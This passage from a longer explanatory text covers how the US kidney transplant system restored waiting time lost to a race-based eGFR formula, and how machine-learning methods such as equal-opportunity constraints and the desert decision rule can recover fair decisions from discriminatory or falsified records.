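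Researchers could narrow the disagreement by checking whether convictions predict reoffending among White defendants from prosperous areas, who have suffered neither racial discrimination nor concentrated poverty. If so, the connection does not depend entirely on those injustices. Researchers could also measure reoffending by self-reports instead of arrests, to see how much of the connection comes from policing.

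Estimating the effect of segregation on crime is harder. The comparison by So and colleagues of neighbourhoods with different HOLC grades shows how a researcher might isolate the effect of one policy, but Loi and colleagues explain high crime as the result of a chain of causes that starts with redlining and continues through segregation, disinvestment, poor schools, unemployment and poverty. An error at any step would carry through to the final estimate, and a court that released people based on that estimate would discover the error only from the number of new victims.

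## Kidney transplant lists: recalculating waiting time after a race-based formula

To repair the effects of a race-based medical formula, the American transplant system had to trace far fewer causes than it takes to work out how far segregation raised a defendant's risk. For more than 20 years, laboratories used formulas that made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than those of other patients with the same test results, so many Black patients joined the transplant queue late. Since January 2023, hospitals have had to search old records, recalculate the results and restore the lost waiting time.

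### The multiplier and the threshold

Doctors judge kidney disease by the glomerular filtration rate, which is how fast the kidneys clean the blood, in millilitres per minute. A healthy adult under 60 normally has a rate above 90, and a patient below 15 will eventually need dialysis or a transplant. The rate is hard to measure directly, so laboratories estimate it from the amount of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood; more creatinine means a lower estimate.

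Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, trace the history of these estimates. The first widely used formula, published in 1999, raised the result by 21 per cent if the patient was Black, on the grounds that Black people have more muscle on average. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) describes the evidence as a few studies with small numbers of Black patients and a false theory about creatinine. A formula called CKD-EPI replaced it in 2009 and reduced the multiplier from 1.21 to 1.159. For a man with more than 0.9 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood, the 2009 formula is:

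estimate = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 (if Black)

The multiplier matters most near an estimate of 20. Adults on the kidney list start to build up waiting time when their estimate falls to 20 or below, or when they start dialysis (Poff, 2022, *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate (eGFR)*). People whose waiting time starts earlier generally get a kidney sooner.

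Suppose a 50-year-old Black man has a creatinine level of 3.41. The formula gives 23.0 with the multiplier and 19.8 without it. A White man of the same age with the same blood test could start waiting at once, but the Black man could not. If his estimate fell by 2 points a year, it would take another year and a half to reach 20.

### How the policy restores lost time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules for allocating donated organs, has banned race-based estimates of kidney function since July 27, 2022. The ban did not restore the waiting time that patients had already lost. A second policy, in force since January 5, 2023, gave hospitals until January 3, 2024 to review everyone on their kidney lists.

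OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* (2022) allows a waiting time modification only if the network's computer system lists the candidate as Black or African American and a record shows an estimate above 20 that would have been 20 or less under a race-neutral formula. Poff gives the example of a candidate whose estimate drops from 22 to 19 when the hospital recalculates it without race. A candidate whose estimate drops from 14 to 11 gains no waiting time for that test, because 14 was already below the threshold of 20.

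As proof, the hospital can submit a laboratory report that shows both a "Black" and a "non-Black" value, which large laboratories used to print routinely. It can also submit the old estimate with a new calculation. The candidate's waiting time then starts on the date of the old test.

The committees that designed the policy considered giving every affected candidate the same amount of time, but rejected this because people had lost very different amounts. The results support their decision. Among candidates who gained time, the median gain was 1.7 years, but a quarter gained 0.9 years or less and a quarter gained at least 3. A flat award of 1.7 years would have given the lowest quarter at least 0.8 years more than their records supported, and the highest quarter at least 1.3 years less.

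Participation was going to be voluntary for hospitals, but it became mandatory after the public consultation showed strong support for a requirement. The committees also considered making each hospital submit a list of the Black candidates it had judged eligible and ineligible. This would have needed another consultation and delayed the policy, so they required only a signed statement that the hospital had finished its review.

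### What the new starting date assumes

The policy accepts any race-neutral formula, and they do not all agree. In 2021 a task force of kidney specialists and patients recommended removing race, and a new version of CKD-EPI replaced the 2009 one. For the same man, it is:

estimate = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

| Formula | Estimate | Low enough to start waiting? |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the multiplier | 23.0 | no |
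| 2009, without the multiplier | 19.8 | yes |
| 2021 | 21.0 | no |

He therefore qualifies if his hospital finds a report with both of the old values, but not if it has only the "Black" value and recalculates with the 2021 formula. The committees discussed requiring the 2021 formula, but decided to give hospitals the same choice of formula for old estimates as for new ones. For patients near the threshold, the hospital's choice can determine whether they get any time back.

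A larger assumption is that the patient would have joined the list as soon as she qualified. Under the ordinary rules, someone who qualifies by an estimate cannot start waiting before the day a hospital registers them, even if their estimate has been at or below 20 for years. The restored date can be earlier than registration. Suppose a Black woman's estimate was 22 in 2018, or 19 without the multiplier. It fell to 20 in 2019 even with the multiplier, but her doctor did not refer her for a transplant until 2022. The policy starts her waiting time in 2018, while a White woman with the same kidneys who was also referred in 2022 starts in 2022.

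Four years is the right credit if the doctor would have referred the Black woman as soon as her estimate reached 20. If the doctor referred all patients late, the multiplier may have delayed her by a year or less. Some committee members raised this problem about patients on dialysis, arguing that late referral affects people of every race. Others replied that an inflated estimate can itself cause a late referral, and the committees kept dialysis patients in the policy.

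No one can know what a doctor would have done in 2018 without the race-based formula. The Supreme Court faced similar uncertainty in the freight case and required workers who had never applied to prove that they would have applied. The transplant network instead gives patients the benefit of the doubt. This probably overcompensates some of them, but investigating each referral would have taken too long for people with failing kidneys.

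### How many gained time, and what it did

Howell (2024), in *1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report*, counted 13,528 patients who had gained waiting time by January 3, 2024. The largest gain was 21 years. All 230 active kidney programmes had signed a statement that their review was complete.

Khazanchi and colleagues published the main evaluation of the recalculation in JAMA Internal Medicine in March 2026. According to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026), 21,119 candidates had gained 51,061 years of waiting time by June 2025, an average of about 2.4 years each. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that 7,484 of them received a kidney during the study.

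Many of those 7,484 people would have received a kidney anyway. To isolate the policy's effect, Khazanchi and colleagues compared trends in transplant rates before and after January 2023. The rate for Black candidates jumped by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings (95 per cent confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0). It then declined by 0.10 a month, but so did the rate for everyone else, which suggests that the decline had a cause other than the policy.

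Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, reached a similar result by another method. They followed 166,099 adults for 14 months before and 14 months after the change and adjusted for differences such as diagnosis, insurance and time on dialysis. Black candidates became more likely to receive a kidney from a deceased donor, while similar candidates of other races did not. Deaths on the waiting list fell over the period, with no apparent difference between Black and other candidates.

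Simple before-and-after figures are less convincing. The *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) compared people who joined the list in the year before the July 2022 ban with those who joined in the year after. Black candidates' chance of getting a deceased donor's kidney within a year rose from 23.7 to 26.9 per cent. Asian candidates' chance rose by about as much, from 18.0 to 21.3 per cent, although the multiplier had never applied to them.

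Li's figures also show how a test of equal outcomes could have missed the wrong done to Black candidates. Before the ban, White candidates' chance was already lower than theirs, at 20.6 per cent. One likely reason is that about three-quarters of Black candidates joined the list after starting dialysis and brought that waiting time with them. The comparison leaves out the time Black candidates lost before joining.

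### Who was missed

Fewer than one in three Black candidates gained waiting time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. HCPLive's totals, 21,119 out of 56,344, give 37 per cent, so the two figures probably cover different groups. Some of the candidates who gained no time had lost none to the race-based formula, but others had lost time and could not prove it.

Removing the race multiplier of 1.159 brings an estimate down to 20 or less only if it was no higher than about 23.2. An estimate that falls by 2 points a year takes about 19 months to drop from 23.2 to 20, and one that falls by 6 points a year takes about 6 months. A patient who had no blood test in that period has no qualifying record, however long the formula delayed them. Some patients learn that they have kidney disease only when their kidneys fail, which doctors call "crashing onto dialysis".

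Obayemi and colleagues examined what happened at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, the largest transplant centre in Illinois. The network had identified 274 Black candidates there for review.

| Result of the review | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Gained waiting time | 109 |
| No qualifying laboratory records available | 104 |
| Already off the list | 26 |
| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

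Blood tests from emergency departments, family doctors and independent laboratories often do not appear in a transplant centre's own system. Obayemi and colleagues suggest that centres employ staff to help patients find these results. One other centre had restored waiting time to 26 per cent of its candidates, and another to 54 per cent. The difference could be due either to their patients or to how thoroughly the centres searched.

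Jesse Schold, a transplant researcher at the University of Colorado, found similar variation across the country. He points out in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026) that people with better access to health care probably have more old test results. If so, the remedy works least well for Black patients who also had poor care. The Northwestern study found no significant difference in insurance, education or neighbourhood deprivation between those who gained time and those who did not, but it was small. It also could not include people who never reached the waiting list, because the policy covers only registered candidates.

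### The other people in the queue

Restoring a candidate's waiting time moves them ahead of others, as back-dated seniority did for drivers under rightful place relief. Khazanchi and colleagues found no significant change in the transplant rate for candidates who were not Black. In a commentary on the study, the physician L. Ebony Boulware took this to suggest that the policy had not harmed people of other races.

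That is slightly overstated. There were about 2.2 times as many other candidates as Black candidates, so if every additional transplant for a Black candidate had meant one fewer for the others, the others' rate would have fallen by about 2.4 per 1,000 listings. The confidence interval for the change in their rate runs from a fall of 1.8 to a rise of 0.7, so the result is consistent with no harm to them, but also with a loss of up to three-quarters of what Black candidates gained.

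The growing supply of kidneys made any loss harder to see. In Li's figures, transplants rose from 49,296 in the two years before the ban to 54,621 in the two years after, and White, Hispanic and Asian patients all received more. But Black patients' share rose from 28.4 to 30.2 per cent. If it had stayed the same, about 980 of the kidneys they received would have gone to other people. The restored waiting time explains only part of the increase in share, because the ban itself also helped Black patients join the list earlier.

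Candidates who moved down the list had done nothing wrong, and a later transplant can mean more months on dialysis. But most of them had been ahead only because the formula had delayed someone else. They have a stronger complaint where the policy gives a Black candidate waiting time for a delay that the formula did not cause.

### Changes and lawsuits in 2025 and 2026

The network has kept and tightened the policy. Hospitals must still check everyone who joins the list, since a person who registers today may have lost waiting time because of a race-based estimate from 2015. In June 2025 the board approved further requirements, starting September 10. OPTN's *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025) requires hospitals to record how they confirm a candidate's race, which sources they search for old results, and what they find. Hospitals also had until September 11, 2026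 to tell everyone registered since January 4, 2024 whether they were eligible.

Confirming race matters because a hospital would not assess a candidate listed as White. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) reports concern during the consultation that careless checks could exclude people of mixed ancestry. The committee declined to give hospitals a standard list of sources to search because hospitals vary so much in size and record systems. Schold said in June 2026 that the policy was still in place.

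Several Black patients have sued over the old formula and the delay in correcting it. In February 2026 a federal judge in Los Angeles was considering whether to let a case against Cedars-Sinai hospital and the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), which operates the network, proceed as a class action (Daily Journal, 2026, *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit*). According to a case summary by the legal research service midpage (2024), the plaintiff, Anthony Randall, alleges that evidence against the multiplier emerged in 2011, more than a decade before the network banned it. In the same month, a judge in Georgia allowed a Black veteran to pursue a claim under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes (Caulder, 2026, *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit*).

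In response to one proposed class action, UNOS has argued that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated the scores, according to Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*. Unlike the Evanston plaintiffs, who opposed redress itself, these plaintiffs want more redress than the policy gives.

### Why this target is easier to calculate

The kidney policy reverses a calculation that anyone can repeat. With the right laboratory report, a hospital can see that the formula kept a particular patient above 20, whereas So and colleagues could estimate the harm of redlining only for whole neighbourhoods. The hospital changes only the formula, so it does not need to imagine the patient as White.

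The network directly took only waiting time from these patients, and it can restore that time by changing a date. A candidate who regains two years then moves up the list.

Correcting the estimates also conflicts little with accuracy. As with label bias, the record was wrong, so a better record should bring a patient's priority closer to her medical need. This is open to some dispute, because a race-neutral formula still gives only an estimate. Obayemi and colleagues describe a "duel over accuracy", in which some specialists thought removing race put politics before science and others saw no scientific merit in sorting patients into Black and not Black.

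The policy is precise partly because it leaves out most of the harm. Black Americans are more than three times as likely as White Americans to suffer kidney failure, and the policy does not consider the causes of that difference. A new waiting-time date also cannot restore the health a patient lost during additional years on dialysis.

### When including race corrects the record

Removing race from a medical formula does not always make it fairer. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) objected that people calling for race-free formulas had not studied how such formulas would affect the quality of medical decisions. One of its examples is the National Cancer Institute's breast cancer calculator, which uses a woman's race along with her age, medical history and number of close relatives with the disease.

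In "Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality", Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) predicted colorectal cancer among nearly 78,000 adults in the American South. A recorded family history of the disease was a weaker predictor for Black participants than for White ones, which fits evidence that doctors' records of Black patients' family histories are less reliable. A model without race underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race improved the predictions and put more Black participants in the high-risk group, which could give them better access to screening.

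An invented example with 1,000 White and 1,000 Black patients shows how this happens. In each group, the 200 patients who have a close relative with the cancer have a 4 per cent risk of getting it, and the other 800 have a 1 per cent risk. The records include every White patient's family history but only half of the Black patients' affected relatives.

| Patients with no recorded family history | Number | Expected cancers | Actual risk | Prediction without race |
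|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 800 | 8 | 1.00% | 1.18% |
| Black | 900 | 12 | 1.33% | 1.18% |

If a clinic offers screening to patients with a predicted risk of at least 1.25 per cent and uses the model without race, it turns away all 900 Black patients, including the 100 whose family history is missing. A model with race predicts a risk of 1.33 per cent for those 100, so the clinic would offer them screening.

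The race term in the kidney formula made Black patients look healthier than they were, while the one in the cancer model offsets an error in another variable that would otherwise make them look healthier than they are. A designer needs to know where the error comes from before deciding whether to remove race.

The cancer correction is also much cruder than the kidney one. It gives all 900 Black patients the same risk of 1.33 per cent, although 800 of them have a risk of 1 per cent and 100 have a risk of 4 per cent. A hospital can recalculate an old kidney estimate because it still has the blood test result, but nobody recorded the family histories needed to identify the 100 higher-risk patients. Doctors would have to ask patients about their relatives again.

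## Learning from falsified records: when correcting for discrimination makes predictions more accurate

A clinic that lacks patients' family histories cannot check how well a race term makes up for them. Researchers can avoid this problem by taking data they treat as correct, falsifying some of it, and testing whether a program trained on the falsified version still predicts the original answers.

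Suppose an employer sorts job applications into strong and weak files. Of the people in group B with strong files, 60 per cent are qualified, but managers recorded 30 per cent of these qualified people as unqualified. The record therefore lists only 42 per cent of the people in group B with strong files as qualified.

| Rule for group B's strong files | Accuracy on the record | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
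| Reject everyone | 58% | 40% |
| Accept everyone | 42% | 60% |

A program fitted to the record will reject everyone, and an employer who tests it on the same record will conclude that its decisions were good. Accepting everyone would be fairer and more accurate, but its measured accuracy against that record would be 16 points lower.

### What an equal-opportunity constraint can recover

Equal opportunity, the half of equalised odds that concerns qualified people, requires an employer to accept them at the same rate in each group. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that a program trained on corrupted records under this constraint can learn the best rule for the true data, even without an estimate of how many records are false.

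Suppose group A has 1,000 applicants and group B has 500. In each group, half the applicants have strong files and half have weak ones. 60 per cent of those with strong files are qualified, as are 40 per cent of those with weak files. The managers recorded group A correctly, but recorded 30 per cent of the qualified people in group B as unqualified.

| Rule | Errors on the record | True errors | Recorded-qualified people accepted (A, B) |
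|---|---|---|---|
| Accept A's strong files, reject all of B | 575 | 650 | 60%, 0% |
| Accept strong files in both groups | 615 | 600 | 60%, 60% |
| Reject everyone | 675 | 750 | 0%, 0% |
| Accept everyone | 825 | 750 | 100%, 100% |

Without a constraint, the program rejects everyone in group B, because that rule makes the fewest errors measured against the falsified records. An equal opportunity constraint excludes that rule. Of the rules that satisfy the constraint, accepting strong files in both groups makes the fewest errors, whether measured against the falsified records or the true labels.

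The constraint works here because the managers falsified strong and weak files at the same rate. Of the 175 people in group B whom they still recorded as qualified, 105 (60 per cent) have strong files, the same share as in the true data. If the managers had falsified only strong files, that share would have been 51 per cent, and the constraint would have ruled out the best rule.

The theorem covers two kinds of corruption. Some people's records may be missing, so that only a share β₁ of group B's qualified people and a share β₀ of its unqualified people remain in the data. Then a share ν of the remaining qualified people may carry a false label. If r is group B's share of the population and η is the share of people about whom the best rule is wrong, the program recovers that rule when:

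(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₁(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₀] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₀ − ηβ₁(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The first inequality means that the best rule makes fewer recorded errors than rejecting everyone, and the second that it makes fewer than accepting everyone. Blum and Stangl show that these two comparisons are enough, because any other rule that satisfies the constraint can be replaced, without adding recorded errors, by one on a straight line between the best rule and one of these extremes.

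In the example, η is 0.4, ν is 0.3 and no records are missing, so the first inequality becomes 0.2 − 0.36r > 0. The constraint therefore works if group B is less than five-ninths of the applicants. If group B had 2,000 members instead of 500, the constrained program would reject everyone in both groups and make 1,500 true errors, compared with 1,400 without the constraint. When the harmed group is small, the larger group's reliable records help the program find the best rule. If group B is at most a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong about fewer than a third of people, the constrained program recovers that rule at any rate of corruption below 100 per cent.

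### Why other corrections can fail

Full equalised odds also requires the employer to accept unqualified people at the same rate in each group. In the example, the best rule violates this requirement. It accepts 40 per cent of group A's unqualified people but 45 per cent of the people in group B recorded as unqualified, because some of them are qualified. When records are missing but none are false, equalised odds works under the same conditions as equal opportunity.

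Demographic parity can cause errors when records are missing. In Blum and Stangl's counterexample, half of each group is qualified and the best rule identifies them perfectly, but half of group B's qualified people are missing from the data. On the remaining records, the best rule accepts half of group A and only a third of group B. To reach parity, the program has to accept some unqualified people from group B or turn away some qualified people from group A.

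Parity does better when records are false but none are missing. In the example with 1,500 applicants, the best rule accepts half of each group, so parity allows it. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) derives conditions under which parity recovers the best rule. With no missing records, these reduce to the conditions for equal opportunity. As printed, the conditions for parity also hold in Blum and Stangl's counterexample, where parity excludes the best rule. They seem to need the further assumption that missing records leave the best rule's acceptance rates equal across groups.

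An employer could instead give more weight to each person in group B recorded as qualified, until the group's qualified share matches group A's. This reweighting works when records are only missing or only false, but can fail when both problems occur. Suppose a quarter of each group is qualified, and group B has 800 members. Two-thirds of its 600 unqualified people are missing from the data, and managers recorded half of its 200 qualified people as unqualified. The data then contain 400 people, 100 of them recorded as qualified. That is still a quarter, so reweighting changes nothing, and a program that rejects everyone in group B matches the records as well as one that uses the right rule.

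### Fairness and accuracy rising together

Also in 2019, Wick, Panda and Tristan tested the idea in *Unlocking Fairness*. They used generated data and COMPAS records, treating reoffending within two years as the true outcome in the COMPAS data. They then falsified labels at various rates, trained several programs on the result, and measured each program against both the falsified labels and the original ones. In the main experiments the two groups had the same true rate of favourable outcomes, which required leaving out some of the COMPAS records.

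Fairer programs were often less accurate when tested against the false labels, as earlier researchers had reported, but they were more accurate when tested against the original labels. This advantage grew with the amount of falsification. Leininger and colleagues later found a similar reversal in the FiND world, but Wick and colleagues had labels that existed before any correction.

The result depends on the groups being truly equal, as Wick and colleagues acknowledge. When they used COMPAS records in which the groups differed, enforcing fairness reduced accuracy until they had falsified enough labels, after which it improved accuracy. The COMPAS records they treated as the truth also omit offences that the police never detected.

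In another experiment, the researchers falsified 20 per cent of labels and also made favourable cases from the disadvantaged group scarcer in the training data. Two standard fairness methods then overcorrected and favoured that group, because they equalised rates in a distorted sample. A third method equalised the program's predictions over a large, undistorted set of people without labels and stayed close to parity throughout. An employer could do something similar with a full list of applicants, even if it had reliable assessments of only a few.

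NeurIPS reviewers accepted *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) for its ideas but remained dissatisfied with its technical contribution and experiments, according to the published decision. More recent experiments support the paper's emphasis on false labels. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), equal opportunity suffered considerably more when the disadvantaged group's favourable outcomes were recorded as unfavourable than when the data included fewer members of the group.

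### Removing race without letting a proxy replace it

There are ways to undo discrimination in the training data besides equalising rates. In *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022) try to remove the influence of race on a decision while leaving the influence of everything else unchanged. Their running example is a bank whose clerks set interest rates partly by race.

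Suppose the fair rate is 8 per cent minus an adjustment for salary, but clerks add 1 point for non-White borrowers and subtract 1 point for White ones. The groups are the same size, and salary is unrelated to race or neighbourhood. Eighty per cent of White borrowers live in wealthy neighbourhoods and 80 per cent of non-White borrowers in poorer ones. If the bank deletes race from the data and trains a program on the rest, the program will charge 0.6 points above the fair rate in poorer neighbourhoods and 0.6 points below it in wealthy ones. The average racial gap falls from 2 points to 0.72, but the program now charges people more for living in poorer neighbourhoods, which the clerks never did.

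Grabowicz and colleagues instead include race when they train the program, so that it does not attribute the effect of the clerks' behaviour to the neighbourhood. They then average its predictions over race, much as Wang, Sridhar and Blei did for sex in the admissions simulation. In the example, this gives exactly the fair rate. If 80 per cent of borrowers were White, everyone's rate would be 0.6 points too low, but nobody would pay more because of race.

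*Learning from Discriminatory Training Data* (2019), a related paper revised in 2023, makes the test explicit by requiring a fair method to perform well on fair data even though it learned from discriminatory data. Its guarantee covers discrimination that adds to or subtracts from the outcome, as the clerks' did. The employer's managers discriminated differently. Falsifying 30 per cent of qualified people's records lowers the recorded rate by 18 percentage points for strong files but only 12 for weak ones. Averaging happens to work there too, since the recorded rate for strong files, weighted by group size, is 54 per cent and the employer would accept them.

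### How far the recovery extends

Blum and Stangl assumed that the best rule is wrong equally often about everyone. Sharma and Deshpande allowed the error rate to vary from person to person, as long as it stays below a fixed limit under one-half and the groups still have equal base rates.

Real applications rarely divide neatly into strong and weak, so Sharma and Deshpande also consider a program that can decline to decide. For example, it might refer anyone with a 40 to 60 per cent chance of being qualified to a human recruiter. They prove that an equal-opportunity constraint can recover the best decisions about everyone else, whatever the distribution of applicants. Another of their results applies to programs that can choose only from a limited set of rules, provided that the best rule would remain best after small changes to the data.

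These results still require the best rule to satisfy equal opportunity in the true data. They also require the corruption to depend only on a person's group and true outcome. A manager who distrusts Black applicants mainly when they apply for senior posts would break this condition.

Sharma and Deshpande also study corruption that builds up over time. Suppose the employer's records pass through two rounds of review, and each round relabels as unqualified 30 per cent of the qualified people in group B who are still recorded as qualified. After both rounds, 51 per cent of the qualified people in group B have false labels. With 1,000 applicants in group A and 500 in group B, the constraint can recover the best rule only if that figure is below 50 per cent, so it would succeed after one round and fail after two.

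### The desert decision rule

An equal-opportunity constraint recovers a good rule without showing how inaccurate the records are. In *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026) try to estimate both the decision each person deserved and the process that distorted it. They take the term "desert" from philosophy, where it means what people deserve for their actions, efforts or abilities.

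The deserved decision is hidden, and the data show only the actual one. With two groups and one further yes-or-no characteristic, the data supply four rates of favourable decisions, while an unrestricted model has twelve unknown quantities. Zhang and colleagues reduce these to four with three main assumptions:

- People with the same relevant characteristics deserve the same decision, whatever their group.
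- Errors go in one direction. Decision-makers never favour undeserving members of the disadvantaged group or turn down deserving members of the advantaged one.
- Some recorded characteristic, such as the quality of a résumé, affects what people deserve but not how likely the decision-maker is to distort it.

Let τ₁ and τ₀ be the shares of people with good and weaker résumés who deserve an interview. Let α be the share of deserving people in the disadvantaged group whom the employer turns down, and β the share of undeserving people in the advantaged group whom it invites. For each level of quality z, the interview rates are:

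disadvantaged group: μ₀z = τz(1 − α)

advantaged group: μ₁z = β + τz(1 − β)

Suppose the data show these rates:

| Résumé | Disadvantaged group | Advantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 42% | 64% |
| Weaker | 28% | 46% |

In the disadvantaged group, discrimination reduces both rates by the same proportion, so the ratio of 42 to 28 is also the ratio of τ₁ to τ₀. Good résumés therefore deserve an interview 1.5 times as often as weaker ones. In the advantaged group, favouritism reduces both refusal rates by the same proportion, so people with good résumés deserve refusal 36/54, or two-thirds, as often. Only one pair of numbers fits both ratios: τ₁ is 60 per cent and τ₀ is 40 per cent. It follows that α is 30 per cent and β is 10 per cent. The general formula is:

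τz = μ₀z(μ₁₁ − μ₁₀) / [μ₀₁(1 − μ₁₀) − μ₀₀(1 − μ₁₁)]

All four quantities can vary with applicants' other characteristics, such as experience or occupation. With limited data, the formula can give impossible answers, such as a probability above 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore model each quantity as a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 1, and choose the curves that make the recorded decisions most probable. This technique, called sieve maximum likelihood, allows the curves to become more complex as the data grow.

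They tested it on simulated data, where they knew which decision each person deserved. The table shows average AUC with 4,000 people when all the assumptions held.

| Method | Predicting deserved decisions | Predicting actual decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Desert decision rule | 0.820 | 0.606 |
| Ordinary program | 0.603 | 0.772 |
| Ordinary program without group membership | 0.766 | 0.628 |
| No average causal effect of group | 0.735 | 0.628 |
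| Earlier method of correcting labels | 0.795 | 0.676 |

An employer that chose a method by its fit to past decisions would pick the one worst at finding deserving people. The new method has a much smaller advantage over the earlier correction method than over the ordinary program, and these data suited the new method.

Zhang and colleagues also introduced errors in both directions. When 10 per cent of the decisions that should have been free of error were wrong, the new rule's AUC fell only to 0.803. But the 95 per cent confidence intervals for overall unfairness contained the true value only 84 per cent of the time. With 2,000 people the figure was 85 per cent, so more data did not help.

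### Résumés with Black and White names

Zhang and colleagues then applied the method to an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent employers 4,870 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names that sounded Black or White. Résumés with White names led to a callback 9.65 per cent of the time, compared with 6.45 per cent for those with Black names. Bertrand and Mullainathan had also classed each résumé as high or low quality, and Zhang and colleagues use this as the characteristic that affects what applicants deserve but not the discrimination they face.

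The paper estimates that 1.61 per cent of the employers' decisions were undeserved, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.85 to 2.36 per cent. This figure depends little on the new method. When names are assigned at random, half the résumés have each kind of name, and errors go in one direction, the share of undeserved decisions must be half the gap in callbacks. The gap was 3.2 percentage points, which gives a share of about 1.6 per cent.

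The method also estimates where the errors occurred. Estimated favouritism towards White names was close to zero almost everywhere. Estimated discrimination against Black names was also near zero for most résumés, but for a cluster of about 100 to 200, employers turned down roughly 60 per cent of deserving applicants. Nearly all of these résumés were for sales representative jobs. Zhang and colleagues connect this with theories that discrimination is more common in jobs with a lot of customer contact. They found the cluster by examining the results, so another experiment should test the explanation.

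They also compared the methods' choices, giving each the same total number of callbacks. The ordinary program rejected 65 per cent of the Black-named résumés that the desert rule would call back, and a program that ignored names rejected 34 per cent. The comparison shows how much the choice of method matters to applicants, but not which method was right, because nobody knows which of these fictitious applicants deserved a callback.

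The assumption about résumé quality is the most doubtful. Employers saw the experience and skills behind the quality label, so quality could have affected how they discriminated. Zhang and colleagues argue that it could not, because employers never saw the label itself. But an employer who stops reading at a Black-sounding name will miss more merit in a good résumé than in a weak one. Suppose that in the earlier example the employer turned down 40 per cent of deserving disadvantaged people with good résumés and 30 per cent of those with weaker ones. The formula would then put the deserved interview rates at 69 and 54 per cent, instead of the true 60 and 40.

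The data can't prove the assumptions true, though they can sometimes prove them false, for instance if the disadvantaged group has the higher interview rate among people with similar files. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend recalculating the results under different violations of the assumptions. In the résumé data, the conclusions changed little under mild or moderate violations but substantially under severe ones.

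### What the records cannot reveal

If an employer knows only that its files list 42 per cent of group B's strong applicants as qualified, it cannot tell what produced that figure.

| What happened | Share truly qualified |
|---|---|
| Managers recorded 30% of qualified people as unqualified | 60% |
| About 52% of qualified people are missing from the files | 60% |
| The files are complete and correct | 42% |

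In Sharma and Deshpande's algebra, the recorded share is (1 − ν)q / [(1 − c)q + c], where q is the true share and c is β₀ divided by β₁. The employer sees only the recorded share, and many combinations of q, ν and c give the same value.

Blum and Stangl suggest estimating the rate of false labels by comparing the groups. In the example with 1,500 applicants, 50 per cent of group A and 35 per cent of group B are recorded as qualified. If the true rates are equal and no records are missing, managers must have falsified the records of 30 per cent of the qualified people in group B. If only 40 per cent of group B is really qualified, they falsified 12.5 per cent, and if 35 per cent is, they falsified none. The estimate therefore depends on an assumption about group B's true rate, which an employer accused of discrimination would dispute.

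A designer can at least state the assumption openly. *ProbLog4Fairness* represents the suspected distortion as a network of probabilities and trains a program to predict the undistorted labels. To test the suspicion, the employer needs evidence from outside the record. It could ask new assessors to review a sample of old applications with the names removed, or follow up some of the people it rejected. The hospitals that corrected kidney estimates had such evidence in old laboratory reports.

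Complete and correct files can still contain historical bias, for example if group B's members went to underfunded schools. The desert decision rule does not correct for this, because it compares people with the same present qualifications. Zhang and colleagues' method lets a decision-maker add support for a disadvantaged group, but the decision-maker has to choose the amount because the method cannot estimate it.

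Because the numbers in these correct files are the same as in the falsified ones, an equal-opportunity constraint would again lead the employer to accept strong files in both groups. This time the recorded errors would be the real ones, so the constraint would make the employer's predictions less accurate, raising errors from 575 to 615.

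## Simulated admission policies: what redress costs at once and over generations

The employer made 40 more errors because it corrected files that were already accurate. Simulations of universities and lenders show how large such losses can be, and whether they shrink once people have used the opportunities they gained.

### A university with two goals

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan and colleagues simulate 100,000 applicants for 50,000 university places. A third of the applicants belong to a racial group that has had fewer educational opportunities. The data come from four equations, in which each u is a separate random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

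- Opportunities are E = 1 + u, or just u in the target group.
- Preparation for university is M = E + u.
- The test score is T = 50 + 4E + 4M + E × M + 7u.
- The chance of graduating is σ(M) for people the university admits and σ(M − 0.5) for people it rejects, who may study elsewhere. As before, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

The university sees only race and test scores, which average 51 in the target group and 60 outside it. It aims to admit people who will graduate and to admit more people from the target group. The value of admitting a student is their chance of graduating, plus a bonus λ if they belong to the target group. With a bonus of 0.25, a target-group applicant with a 50 per cent chance of graduating counts as much as another applicant with a 75 per cent chance. People may disagree about the size of the bonus.

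Nilforoshan and colleagues then find the best policy that satisfies each of five causal fairness rules.

| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual predictive parity | Among rejected applicants, the same share of each group would have graduated if admitted |
| Counterfactual equalised odds | Equal admission rates among people who would graduate if admitted, and among people who would not |
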